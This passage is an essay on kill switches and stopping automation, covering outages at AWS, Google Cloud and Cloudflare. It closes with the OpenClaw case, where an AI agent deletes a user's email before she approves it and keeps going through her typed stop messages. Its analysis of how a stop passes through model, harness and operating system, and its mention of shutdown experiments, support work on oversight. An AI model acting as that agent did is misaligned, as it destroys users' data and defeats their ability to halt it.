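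Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained the design further in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. To make the Enactors' behaviour easier to reason about, the team had them take turns. An Enactor must hold a lock before it changes an address, and if another Enactor has the lock, it waits and tries again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactors had to work even when DynamoDB was down, so Howard's team stored the lock as a text record in Route 53. This avoided the kind of circular dependency that trapped Facebook.

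### The race

A race condition is a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. With the made-up plan numbers from Howard's talk, this one went as follows:

1. An Enactor started applying plan 110, after checking that it was newer than the plan in force.
2. It failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. Meanwhile the Planner kept writing plans and the other Enactors kept applying them.
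3. A second Enactor finished applying plan 145 and began deleting plans much older than that.
4. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced plan 145 with plan 110. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted plan 110, which left the address pointing to no servers at all.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. New plans kept coming and might have fixed the problem within moments, but the Enactors could not apply them. Whenever an Enactor changes the main record, it also updates a rollback record, which lets operators return to the plan just replaced. Route 53 makes both changes or neither. The Enactors' code could not handle the fact that the plan in force no longer existed, so neither change could be made.

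Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the real defect was that a missing record could halt the automation, and that the race merely exposed it. If AWS's explanation is right, deleting the same record by hand would have caused the same outage. The argument seems right about the length of the outage, and Howard said that DynamoDB would otherwise have recovered very quickly. AWS has not published the code, so outsiders cannot tell why the missing record halted the automation.

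Three Enactors protected DynamoDB against a broken machine or a lost data centre, but not against a flaw in the code that all three ran. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that engineers had added for reliability and that together caused the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing changes and the rollback record.

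Drift also contributed to the outage. Afterward, the team built a formal model, a mathematical description that a computer can search for sequences of events that break the rules. The original design passed this check. According to Howard, the code had diverged from that design over time in small details, and those differences made the race condition possible. Although the automation had drifted, the means of switching it off still worked.

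### Repair by hand

The engineers took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the cause. Gergely Orosz reports that a smaller network fault had begun within the same minute and looked like the explanation, so the response team worked on that first. The DynamoDB team was also getting hundreds of alarms. One of them directly indicated the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find that alarm.

The repair took another 107 minutes. The team had practised for stalled updates, but many of its tools worked through the Enactor, which had broken. The team had never overwritten these records by hand, because the automation had always done so reliably. At 1:15 a.m. engineers forced working addresses into the DNS of an internal network, which restored some of AWS's own services and tools. To repair the public DNS record, they stopped the automation so it could not interfere, deleted the broken entry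 and pointed a new one to a backup DNS plan. They finished at 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected over the next fifteen minutes as their stored copies of the empty answer expired.

Stopping the automation before repairing the record was sensible, even though the Enactors were stuck, because the repair might have restarted them with the flaw still in place.

AWS also turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every other region, because the same race could have happened in any of them. It finished at 5:38 a.m., nearly six hours after the outage began. The system is easy to leave off because existing records stay as they are and keep directing traffic. AWS could not use the automation to add capacity, but it plans capacity weeks or months ahead. Frozen records were therefore a safe state, and the team could take its time over the correction. AWS started deploying the new code on 24 October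 and had the automation running everywhere by 28 October.

### Stopping every copy

AWS has not explained how it delivered the stop command to all those Enactors. For any system with many copies, the arithmetic is unfavourable. Suppose there are n copies, and each independently misses a stop command with probability p. All n of them obey with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance that at least one keeps running = 1 − (1 − p)^n

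AWS had 38 regions, by Gergely Orosz's count. With three Enactors in each, that makes 114 copies.

| Copies | Each misses 1 command in 100 | Each misses 1 command in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 114 | 68% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If each Enactor has a 1% chance of being broken at a given moment, again independently, all three in a region are broken at once only one time in a million. But if each misses 1% of stop commands, at least one of the three keeps running about one time in 34. To reduce the chance that at least one of all 114 keeps running to 1%, each could miss no more than about one command in 11,000.

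One remaining copy may be enough to cause the damage. In DynamoDB, one slow Enactor overwrote the work of the other two. At Knight, a technician missed one server out of eight. Similarly, one dry probe was enough to block the emergency stop at Taum Sauk.

The formula assumes that copies miss the command independently. If they all listen on one channel and it fails, they all miss the command. Sharing a channel lowers the chance that at least one copy survives, but it also means that a failed stop leaves every copy running.

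The stop is better placed at a point every copy has to pass through. Every Enactor needs permission to write to Route 53, so withdrawing that permission should halt them all, including any that never received a stop command. Switching off only the Planner would be less thorough, because an Enactor can still be working through an old plan, which is what caused the outage.

Operators also have to deal with supervisors, programs that restart or replace whatever has gone down. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues describe one from a large gaming platform in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026). Each active server regularly sends it a "heartbeat" message. If the messages stop, the supervisor puts that server to sleep and wakes an idle one. A server that an operator has deliberately shut down also sends no heartbeat, so a supervisor like this would start a replacement.

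Suppose ten copies are running, an operator shuts one down every 10 seconds, and a supervisor replaces each one after 30 seconds. No more than three copies are ever down at once, so at least seven keep running however long the operator continues. To shut them all down, the operator first has to stop the supervisor and anything that restarts it.

### When a failure outlasts its cause

DynamoDB was back by 2:40 a.m., but AWS did not fully restore new server launches until 1:50 p.m. Part of the reason is a pattern that *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev et al., 2021) calls metastable failure. A trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions keep it there after the trigger has gone. Aleksey Charapko, a co-author of the paper, compares it to a cereal box that a small jolt can knock over but that takes much more effort to stand up again. *Metastable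 Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) identified 22 cases in public incident reports.

In AWS's case, the bad state arose in a program called DropletWorkflow Manager. The program holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary right to manage it, and has to check in with the server every few minutes to keep the lease. The check needs DynamoDB, so leases expired during the database outage, and AWS does not launch anything new on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out before finishing, and it then queued more attempts.

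An example with invented numbers shows how this can go on indefinitely. Suppose the program handles 100 attempts a minute in order of arrival, each attempt expires after five minutes, and expired attempts take as long to handle as valid ones. If 400 servers need leases, all of them get one within four minutes. If 2,000 need leases, the first 500 succeed. The other 1,500 attempts expire, and their replacements join the queue behind them. The program takes fifteen minutes to reach the replacements, which have expired by then too. From then on, the program works at full speed but restores no servers, and the queue keeps growing. If someone empties the queue and admits 400 attempts at a time, the remaining 1,500 servers all get leases within fifteen minutes.

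AWS's engineers did something similar after several other measures had failed. They had no established procedure. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines that ran the program, and the restarts cleared those machines' queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease. The trigger had by then been gone for three hours, so this part of the outage fits the definition well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues observe that incident reports repeatedly describe live failures of this kind ending only after drastic measures, such as restarting a system or cutting its communications. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) shows that waiting can be useless, with a simulated queue that had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell.

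Metastable failure was a familiar idea at AWS. Five months before the outage, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) showed how engineers could predict when a service is vulnerable to it in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a paper with Amazon authors. Three days after the outage, Charapko said he would not be surprised if metastable failure was at least partly to blame (Payette, 2025, *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*).

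The empty DNS record is a weaker example. It also remained after its trigger had passed, but no cycle of work was sustaining it. The Enactors had stopped making progress, and one correct record was enough to restore the service.

The trouble with health checks is harder to classify. AWS's Network Load Balancer service regularly tests its own machines and removes any that fail. From 5:30 a.m. it was putting new servers into use before they had received their network settings, which were delayed by a backlog in another program. The tests alternately failed and passed, so the service kept removing healthy machines from DNS and restoring them. This overloaded the testing system and delayed its checks, which triggered automatic failover. Failover is supposed to steer traffic away from a failed group of data centres, but here it took working capacity out of service.

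AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped. They left it off until 2:09 p.m., after server launches had recovered. This was riskier than freezing DNS records, because for those four and a half hours the service lacked an automatic defence against a real failure.

Earlier research mostly equated metastable failure with lasting overload, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues include systems that swing back and forth. On the gaming platform, a few crashes overloaded the remaining servers, which began to miss heartbeats. The supervisor put them to sleep before their replacements were awake, so the replacements were overloaded in turn. AWS's health checks behaved similarly. But the backlog that triggered the problem lasted until 10:36, an hour after engineers disabled failover, so it is impossible to know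 whether the switching would have continued without the backlog.

For the gaming platform, Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a supervisor that delays each sleep command until the replacements are working. The delay must be longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the time the supervisor waits for a heartbeat, so if those are 60 and 10 seconds, it must be longer than 70 seconds. Similarly, AWS chose to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Both measures restrain the automation without waiting for a person to notice a problem.

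Other automation made the outage worse by replacing machines when replacements were scarce. After health checks failed, automation terminated servers that ran parts of Lambda, an AWS service for running small programs. Redshift, a data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, and the unfinished replacements made customers' systems unavailable. Engineers acted at 6:45 a.m. to stop the backlog of replacements from growing, but did not finish restoring the affected systems until 4:05 the next morning.

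### A restart nobody had needed for years

Redundancy can also hide how disruptive a full shutdown has become. On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer investigating slow billing for S3, the company's storage service, mistyped part of a command that removed servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the command removed so much capacity that two subsystems needed a full restart. One tracked the location of every stored object, and the other allocated space for new ones.

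S3 could normally lose many servers without customers noticing. AWS could therefore replace machines a few at a time, and had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions "for many years". S3 had grown enormously in the meantime, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. S3 returned to normal four hours and seventeen minutes after the command. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the individual entries on its public status page because the page's control panel depended on S3.

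This is an unusual form of drift. The system had grown, so the restart procedure could have become slower without anyone changing it. Operators who do not know how long a restart will take have good reason to hesitate before stopping the system completely.

AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. This should prevent a repeat of the accident. It would also obstruct anyone trying to shut a subsystem down on purpose, unless the tool has an override, which the report does not mention.

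More practice would help with both problems, and after the 2025 outage AWS promised to test the recovery of server leases. But separating emergency changes from routine ones can reduce practice. Howard described a possible "fast lane" for urgent DNS updates and a "slow lane" for everything else. Most of the plans that the Enactors were racing to apply were not urgent, and with fewer of them the race would not have surfaced. But engineers would rarely use the fast lane, and might discover only in an emergency that it no longer worked. Howard did not think the choice was obvious.

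## Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025, and two kill switches in use

AWS's engineers had to improvise much of their recovery. In two other outages in 2025, engineers at Google and Cloudflare used kill switches built for the purpose. Google's switch ended a worldwide failure but took half an hour to deliver. Cloudflare's switch caused an outage because staff used it on a type of rule it had never been tried on.

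### A quota check that crashed in every region

Before Google Cloud answers a request from a customer's program, a service called Service Control checks that the sender is authorised and within its quota, the cap on how much it may use. Each region runs its own copies of Service Control, which read policies from a database in that region. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies any policy change to every region within seconds.

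Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, traces the outage to a new quota check that Google added to Service Control on 29 May. Google installed the code one region at a time to catch problems early. But the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none came during the rollout, so each region looked healthy and Google went on to the next. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), the engineer Lorin Hochstein compares such dormant code to a land mine.

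At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields. When the new check tried to use a missing value, it had no code to handle the error and crashed Service Control. Each copy restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Gmail, Google Drive and dozens of cloud products began to fail, though servers that customers were already renting kept running.

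An earlier outage at Google had followed much the same course. According to Google's *Emergency Response*, engineers had carefully tested a new feature on part of the system, but not with one rare configuration keyword. A later change used that keyword and went out worldwide, and programs across the company began crashing and restarting. The engineer who had sent the change reversed it within five minutes. This was partly luck, because the engineer happened to be following the channels where colleagues were complaining about losing access to the corporate network.

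### Forty minutes with a red button

The new quota check came with a "red button", a switch that would make Service Control skip the check. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, advise engineers to identify such a button before making any risky change. The button should be simple, easy to trigger, and able to reverse or shut down whatever is going wrong. They recall that Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because an engineer unplugged a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

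Google's times for 12 June fit the stop-time sum as follows:

| Part of the stop time | What happened | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Engineers began work on the problem | 2 |
| Decision | They found the cause and chose the red button | 8 |
| Delivery | They got the button ready | 15 |
| Delivery | They rolled it out to every region | 15 |
| Taking effect | The us-central1 region recovered fully | about 120 |

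Google rounded these figures, and some of them are upper limits. The last row assumes that the 2 hours and 40 minutes Google gives for us-central1, one of its larger regions, are counted from the start of the outage. According to Google's status updates, collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), the whole incident lasted three hours.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes but took another 30 to deliver the stop, whereas at Knight Capital the decision took longest. Google does not explain why the button took 15 minutes to prepare, or why it took another 15 to reach regions that the bad policy had reached in seconds. Congdon (2025) infers from the quick choice of the button that it was probably always the safety plan for the new check, and suggests that the team may have expected it to work faster. If so, a timed trial in one region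 could have corrected that expectation beforehand.

Google says the new check should also have had a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects or regions at a time. Code behind a flag is off by default, whereas code with only a red button runs everywhere until someone turns it off. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, where engineers test code before release. Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the fault took two weeks to appear in live use. The doubt is fair, because a flag would have helped only if a policy with blank fields had appeared while the check was still limited to a few places.

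The button let Service Control start again, but so many copies restarted together in us-central1 that their requests overloaded the policy database. Service Control didn't use the usual precaution, randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits before trying again, roughly doubles its wait after every failure, and varies the wait at random.

The wait must be random to spread out the requests. Suppose 6,000 copies restart and the database can answer 100 requests a second. If every copy waits exactly 60 seconds, the database still receives 6,000 requests at once. If each waits a random time of up to 60 seconds, the database receives about 100 a second and can answer them all. Google's system lacked this protection, so its engineers had to slow the restarts and direct traffic to other databases.

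If the button had taken effect instantly, it would have saved about 30 minutes everywhere. A gentler restart might have saved up to two hours in us-central1. The stop path includes both the button's rollout and the restart, but a test that ended when the button reached the last server would have measured only the rollout.

Google also promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that if one check breaks, requests go through without it. That is a reasonable safe state for a quota check, since at worst some customers briefly exceed their allowance. But the same service also checks that senders are authorised, and failing open there would be dangerous. Google therefore also plans to separate the functions.

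### A kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors and, among other things, filter out attacks. In early December 2025 its engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They increased how much of each request the filter could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, and released the change gradually. An internal tool for testing new filter rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off on 5 December.

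Cloudflare staff used a kill switch designed to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. The switch works through a configuration system that reaches all of the company's servers within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). Staff had used it successfully several times before, and they followed its written procedure.

A rule in Cloudflare's filter has two parts. The first selects some traffic, and the second is an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". The action "execute" tells the filter to work through another set of rules. The testing tool used a rule of this type to run its test rules, and nobody had ever applied the kill switch to one. The error arose in three steps:

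1. Normally, when the filter carries out an "execute" rule, it creates a record for that rule's results. The kill switch made the filter skip the rule, as it should, so the filter never created the record.
2. After going through all the rules, the program collected their results. For each rule it asked whether the action was "execute". For the disabled rule the answer was still yes, because the switch had not changed the rule's type.
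3. The program therefore tried to write the results into the record. There was no record, so the program failed and the server answered the visitor's request with an error message.

One extra condition, checking that the record existed, would have prevented the failure.

The outage affected customers who were on the older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests along, and who used its standard set of filter rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled, and almost every request to their sites failed. The outage lasted 25 minutes, so the loss of traffic was roughly equivalent to a complete outage of seven minutes:

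0.28 × 25 = 7

Cloudflare's timing was almost the reverse of Google's. The change went out at 08:47 UTC, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal reached the whole network a minute later because it used the same fast system as the faulty change. Most of the delay came in the 21 minutes between declaring the incident and reversing the change, although Cloudflare says that staff identified the problem shortly after the change went out.

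### Why past successes were weak evidence

The switch's good record told Cloudflare little about "execute" rules. If a device fails with probability p each time, and independently, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a common rule of thumb for the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 30 successes, for example, an engineer could be fairly confident that the switch fails less than about one time in ten. But this assumes that the next use resembles the earlier ones. A program takes some paths through its code, called branches, only under certain conditions. None of the earlier uses at Cloudflare had taken the branch that failed, so their success was not evidence that it would work.

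A proof test of a stop function therefore needs to cover each kind of thing the function is supposed to stop. Cloudflare names four actions and had two versions of its proxy in service, so eight tests would have covered every pairing. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since ten independent yes-or-no settings already produce 1,024. But listing the types of rule the switch could disable would have shown that one was missing from the switch's record.

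The error had been in the code for many years, and Cloudflare does not describe any change that introduced it. If "execute" rules were added after the kill switch, the switch became incomplete as the system grew; if not, it was defective from the start.

Cloudflare was fortunate, in one respect, to discover the error while turning off an idle tool, because engineers could safely reverse the order. If an "execute" rule had been causing serious harm, reversing the order would have brought that harm back. Staff would have had to choose between the harm and the failure caused by the kill switch while they looked for another fix.

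Cloudflare points out that programming languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of mistake, and that its newer proxy, written in Rust, did not fail. That is a good reason to replace the old code, but Rust's compiler can only force programmers to acknowledge a possible error, not to respond to it sensibly. Three weeks earlier, the same Rust proxy had crashed on a file that was too large, because a programmer had left an error unhandled.

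In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Hochstein remains "a huge fan of killswitches" but argues that every feature that makes a system more reliable also makes it more complex and gives it new ways to fail. He is right, but this is a bigger problem for some designs than others. A switch that withdraws a permission or cuts a connection adds less code than one that has to disable part of a calculation and leave the rest working.

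### Locked out by a login page

Cloudflare's longer outage, on 18 November 2025, kept some of its customers from intervening. When the core proxy failed, so did several Cloudflare products that relied on it, including Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human. The login page of Cloudflare's dashboard used Turnstile, so customers who had not already logged in and had no access token for their programs could not change their settings.

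Prince (2025) reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the dashboard was hard to reach during two periods totaling two and a half hours. The first ran from 11:30 to 13:10 UTC and ended when engineers let a data store that the dashboard relied on bypass the failed proxy. The second ran from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, when a backlog of people trying to log in overwhelmed the dashboard.

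Some customers urgently needed to log in because their sites were turning real people away. On the older proxy, the fault gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them as probable bots, and these sites blocked bots by score. Switching off the blocking rule would have been a simple fix, but customers who were logged out couldn't reach the setting.

Cloudflare's staff had trouble reaching tools they needed, much as Facebook's had in 2021. *Code Orange* (2025), the plan Cloudflare published after the two outages, acknowledges that the company's security systems blocked team members' access in both. This may explain part of the 21-minute gap in December, though Cloudflare does not say how much delay the lockouts caused.

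The same weakness had appeared in July 2019, when a faulty firewall rule overloaded Cloudflare's servers. BYU's *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, a summary of the company's report, notes that the failure also affected services needed to mitigate it. Google had a related problem in June 2025. Its public status page ran on infrastructure that had failed, so Google did not notify customers until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and could not detect the fault themselves.

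### What Cloudflare repaired

Cloudflare gave the Code Orange work priority over everything else. Its *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that the work was complete. Before the programme, only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's break-glass procedures, which gave access to only a limited set of tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services, and emergency scripts. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 people practised using them in a drill across the engineering department.

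The drill matters because people can fail to use access that works technically. In *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of Google's book on secure and reliable systems, Joyner, McCune and Shipitsyn recommend setting a maximum time between exercises for each person on call. They also warn about passwords and keys that expire quickly. These are good for security in ordinary times, but if an outage outlasts them, responders lose access partway through the repair. In November, people already logged in to Cloudflare Access, the company's login product for internal applications, kept their access while most new logins failed. In a longer outage, they would have lost it as their sessions expired.

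To make its repairs last, Cloudflare has written its engineering standards into a set of rules it calls the Codex. AI systems check code against the rules and flag violations, which a person must then review. One rule requires services to check that their dependencies are in the expected state. Cloudflare believes the rules would have blocked the faulty code behind both outages.

This is one of the few measures in these cases aimed directly at drift, where small changes are too numerous for people to examine each one closely. Reviewing only new changes would not have found the kill-switch error, which was already years old. Cloudflare says it applies the rules to its entire codebase, which gives the review a better chance of finding such errors. Even so, code review complements testing the switch but can't replace it.

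Cloudflare also now sends out most configuration changes in stages, using a system called Snapstone that monitors network health at each stage and automatically reverses a change that causes trouble. Cloudflare designed it to cover settings like the one that triggered the December outage.

### Gradual rollout against instant stops

Gradual rollout makes a bad stop order less dangerous, but it may slow a good one. In 2019, Cloudflare's firewall rules skipped the normal release stages so that defences against new attacks could go out quickly (Willison, 2019). A faulty rule therefore reached the whole network at once, causing an outage. Cloudflare ended the outage with a "global kill" that disabled the standard firewall rules everywhere. The Register (2019) reports that the kill took effect nearly half an hour after the trouble began, and that engineers had spent 20 minutes working out which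 system was responsible. Spreading the kill over another 30 minutes would have roughly doubled the outage for the last sites to recover.

How fast a stop order should travel depends on how much harm it is meant to stop. Suppose a fault affects a share h of a network's traffic. Sending the stop out evenly over 30 minutes delays the cure by 15 minutes on average, compared with sending it instantly. But suppose there is also a chance q that the order is itself faulty. If engineers send a faulty order instantly, it knocks out the remaining traffic for 25 minutes, the length of Cloudflare's December outage. If they send it gradually, they catch the mistake before it does noticeable damage. The expected costs are equal when:

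(1 − q) × 15h = q × 25(1 − h)

The gradual method is better above that value of q. Engineers could also try the order on a few servers for three minutes before sending it everywhere, which would change the 15 in the formula to 3.

| Traffic already affected | Gradual rollout beats an instant stop if the chance of a faulty order exceeds | A three-minute trial beats an instant stop if the chance exceeds |
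|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 6% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 38% | 11% |
| 90% | 84% | 52% |

On 5 December the testing tool was doing no harm, so Cloudflare had no need to turn it off everywhere at once. Its mistake was to send a routine change through an emergency channel. On 12 June, Google's service was failing in every region, so a faulty red button could have done little further damage, and speed mattered far more than caution. For cases between these extremes, a short trial seems a good choice. It would probably have caught Cloudflare's error, which appeared immediately and triggered alerts within three minutes. It would not catch an error that stays hidden until some later event, as the one in Google's quota check did.

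Joyner and colleagues propose building one release system that can go as fast as anyone might need, and limiting its speed by policy. In an emergency, staff raise the limit and otherwise use their everyday tools. This avoids the need for a separate, faster system for urgent updates, such as the one Amazon's engineers considered, which could stop working without anyone noticing. The proposal seems right about delivery, but it would not have helped Cloudflare. Cloudflare's kill switch already used a heavily exercised delivery system, but what the order did once it arrived was untested.

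A system that automatically undoes the latest change when it detects errors could also wrongly reverse a stop order sent during an outage, when errors are high regardless of the order's effect. To avoid this, it would have to compare error rates on servers that have received the order with those on servers that have not. Cloudflare has said only that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly, so it is unclear how quickly a kill-switch order now reaches its servers.

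Slowing down ordinary changes also limits the harm they do while people are still looking for a way to stop them. Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026, which arose from the Code Orange work itself, is an example. Some customers have Cloudflare announce their own blocks of internet addresses to the rest of the internet, and engineers had automated the removal of blocks that customers no longer wanted announced. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the new clean-up task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value empty in its request, so the server returned every block. The task then started deleting them one after another.

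An engineer identified the task after 50 minutes, shut it down and disabled its schedule so that it would not run again. By then Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 22 a minute. The task would have needed more than three hours to finish at that rate, and because it was so slow, about three-quarters of the blocks had not been withdrawn when it was stopped. An automatic halt after 50 withdrawals would have stopped it in a little over two minutes. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker of this kind, which will stop further changes when they happen too fast or too widely. Restoring the blocks took until 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after the task had stopped.

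Google is applying similar limits to the AI agents it is developing to deal with outages. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, requires every agent action to be "highly interruptible" and every agent to have its own rate limits and circuit breakers. The tools agents use must also offer a dry run, which predicts an action's effects before anything changes. A dry run of Cloudflare's clean-up task could have revealed that the task was about to delete every block. A dry run of the kill switch would have exposed the error only if it had continued to the step that collects the results, because the step that skips the rule worked correctly.

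## The OpenClaw inbox incident, 2026, and the route a stop takes through an AI agent

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that her AI agent, OpenClaw, had begun deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It passes their messages to a language model and carries out the commands the model writes. OpenClaw had a stop command, but nothing Yue typed triggered it, whereas the engineers at Google and Cloudflare had known how to use their switches.

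### Four messages from a phone

Willison (2026) quotes the posts and describes the screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshots show it running commands to search the inbox and get rid of old mail. It labelled one a "nuclear option", which would trash everything from before 15 February that was not already on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue had to run to the Mac mini, the desktop computer hosting OpenClaw, and stop it there.

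The screenshots do not show how many emails the agent deleted or why it had stopped waiting for approval. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the shortening of a long conversation history, and that her instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process. The mention of a keep list fits this explanation, since the agent evidently still had the task and some earlier decisions but not that instruction. PC Gamer (2026) suggested that none of it might be real, because Yue never tried the word "stop" by itself. That seems a weak reason for doubt, since someone who has been giving a program instructions in sentences will naturally tell it to stop in a sentence.

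But compaction can explain only why the deletions began, not why Yue's later messages failed to stop them. Those messages restated the lost instruction more bluntly, so a model that had processed them would have had the instruction again.

### How an agent loses an instruction

A language model retains nothing from one step to the next, so at every step the harness sends it the conversation so far, including the output of earlier commands. When the conversation gets too long for the model to accept, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model chooses its next action without that instruction.

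Suppose the harness has room for 200,000 tokens and each email adds 500. Compaction begins after 400 emails. A test inbox of 50 emails would use only 25,000 tokens, so weeks of trials on it would never reach compaction. A long job may also go through compaction several times. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving the instruction, the chance that it survives ten of them is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

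Newer models accept much longer conversations, but agents do not always use the extra room. According to the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.9.2* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts 1,050,000 tokens, but OpenClaw limits the model's input to 272,000 by default. The same release fixed a fault that had kept some command output from reaching the summariser. Before then, a summary could be incomplete even if the model accurately summarised everything it received.

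Compaction could remove Yue's rule because it existed only as a sentence in the conversation. A rule that the harness enforces, such as holding every delete command until the user approves it, stays in force after compaction.

### Why nothing she typed stopped it

OpenClaw's harness compares incoming messages with a list of stop commands and acts on a match itself, without involving the model. According to OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a message at the time had to be either the command `/stop` or exactly one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". The check ignored capitalization but didn't allow extra words, so it treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that "stop" alone would have aborted the run, and that she could repeat it if several tasks were queued.

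The stop was therefore out of reach in the same sense as the escalator button at Davis station, which riders passed without pressing. Yue's case is more excusable than theirs, because most people would think that what she did amounted to pressing the button.

A message that does not match the list takes a slower route. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the default is now as follows:

1. The message arrives while the agent is working, and OpenClaw puts it in a queue.
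2. OpenClaw finishes all the commands that the model has already requested in the current step.
3. OpenClaw adds the queued messages to the end of the conversation.
4. The model reads the conversation and chooses what to do next.

A message asking the agent to stop cannot have any effect before the fourth step, and then works only if the model interprets it correctly and complies. If the run cannot accept new messages, they wait until it ends. OpenClaw's *Command queue* lists two settings that make every ordinary message wait this way, one of which was the default in an earlier version. If Yue's copy used either setting, her messages would have reached the model only after it had finished deleting. The screenshots don't show whether her messages were still in the queue or the model had processed them and continued deleting.

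Under another setting, `interrupt`, any new message aborts the current run, so Yue's question at 6:00 would have stopped it. But a passing remark can also end hours of useful work.

A person can try to stop an agent at three levels, which fail in different ways:

| What carries out the stop | How a person triggers it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model | An ordinary message | The message is still queued, or the model misreads or disregards it |
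| The harness | A listed phrase or a button | The wording does not match, or the work has moved outside the main loop |
| The operating system | Killing the processes on the computer | One process survives, or the harness resumes the work when it restarts |

Only the first depends on the model's cooperation, which Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiments give reason not to count on.

### Deletions between "stop" and stopping

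An example with invented numbers shows how much the level matters. Suppose an agent's model requests five commands at each step. Each command deletes 40 emails in eight seconds, or five a second. After all five commands have run, the model takes ten seconds to choose the next five. The user sends a stop three seconds into the first command, when 3,000 old emails are left.

| What happens | Seconds until deletion ends | Emails deleted after "stop" |
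|---|---|---|
| The harness or operating system kills the running command at once | 0 | 0 |
| The harness lets the running command finish and starts no more | 5 | 25 |
| The model reads the message after all five commands, and complies | 37 | 185 |
| The user runs to the computer and kills the processes there | 90 | 385 |
| The harness stops the loop, but one long script is deleting everything in the background | 600 | 3,000 |
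| The message waits until the run is over | 750 | 3,000 |

Even if the model obeys perfectly, the agent removes at least 160 more emails when the user pleads with it to stop than when the user sends a stop phrase the harness recognises. Running to the computer lets the agent remove even more, but this method does not depend on how OpenClaw handles messages. The damage may have been milder than these figures imply, since the agent's comment was about trashing mail, and most mail services let people recover trashed messages for a while.

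OpenClaw's automatic monitoring would not have helped because, as OpenClaw describes it, the program can abort a session that has stopped making progress, and an agent deleting five emails a second is still making progress. A cap on the number of deletions would have stopped the agent, much as an exposure limit would have stopped Knight's router.

### What OpenClaw changed

Within days, the developers added 14 stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the harness ignore punctuation at the end of a message. A test in the same change confirmed that "do not do that" would still not count as a stop command. The developers soon reversed that decision, and the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list the phrase as a stop command, along with stop words in several other languages, so all three of Yue's orders would now work.

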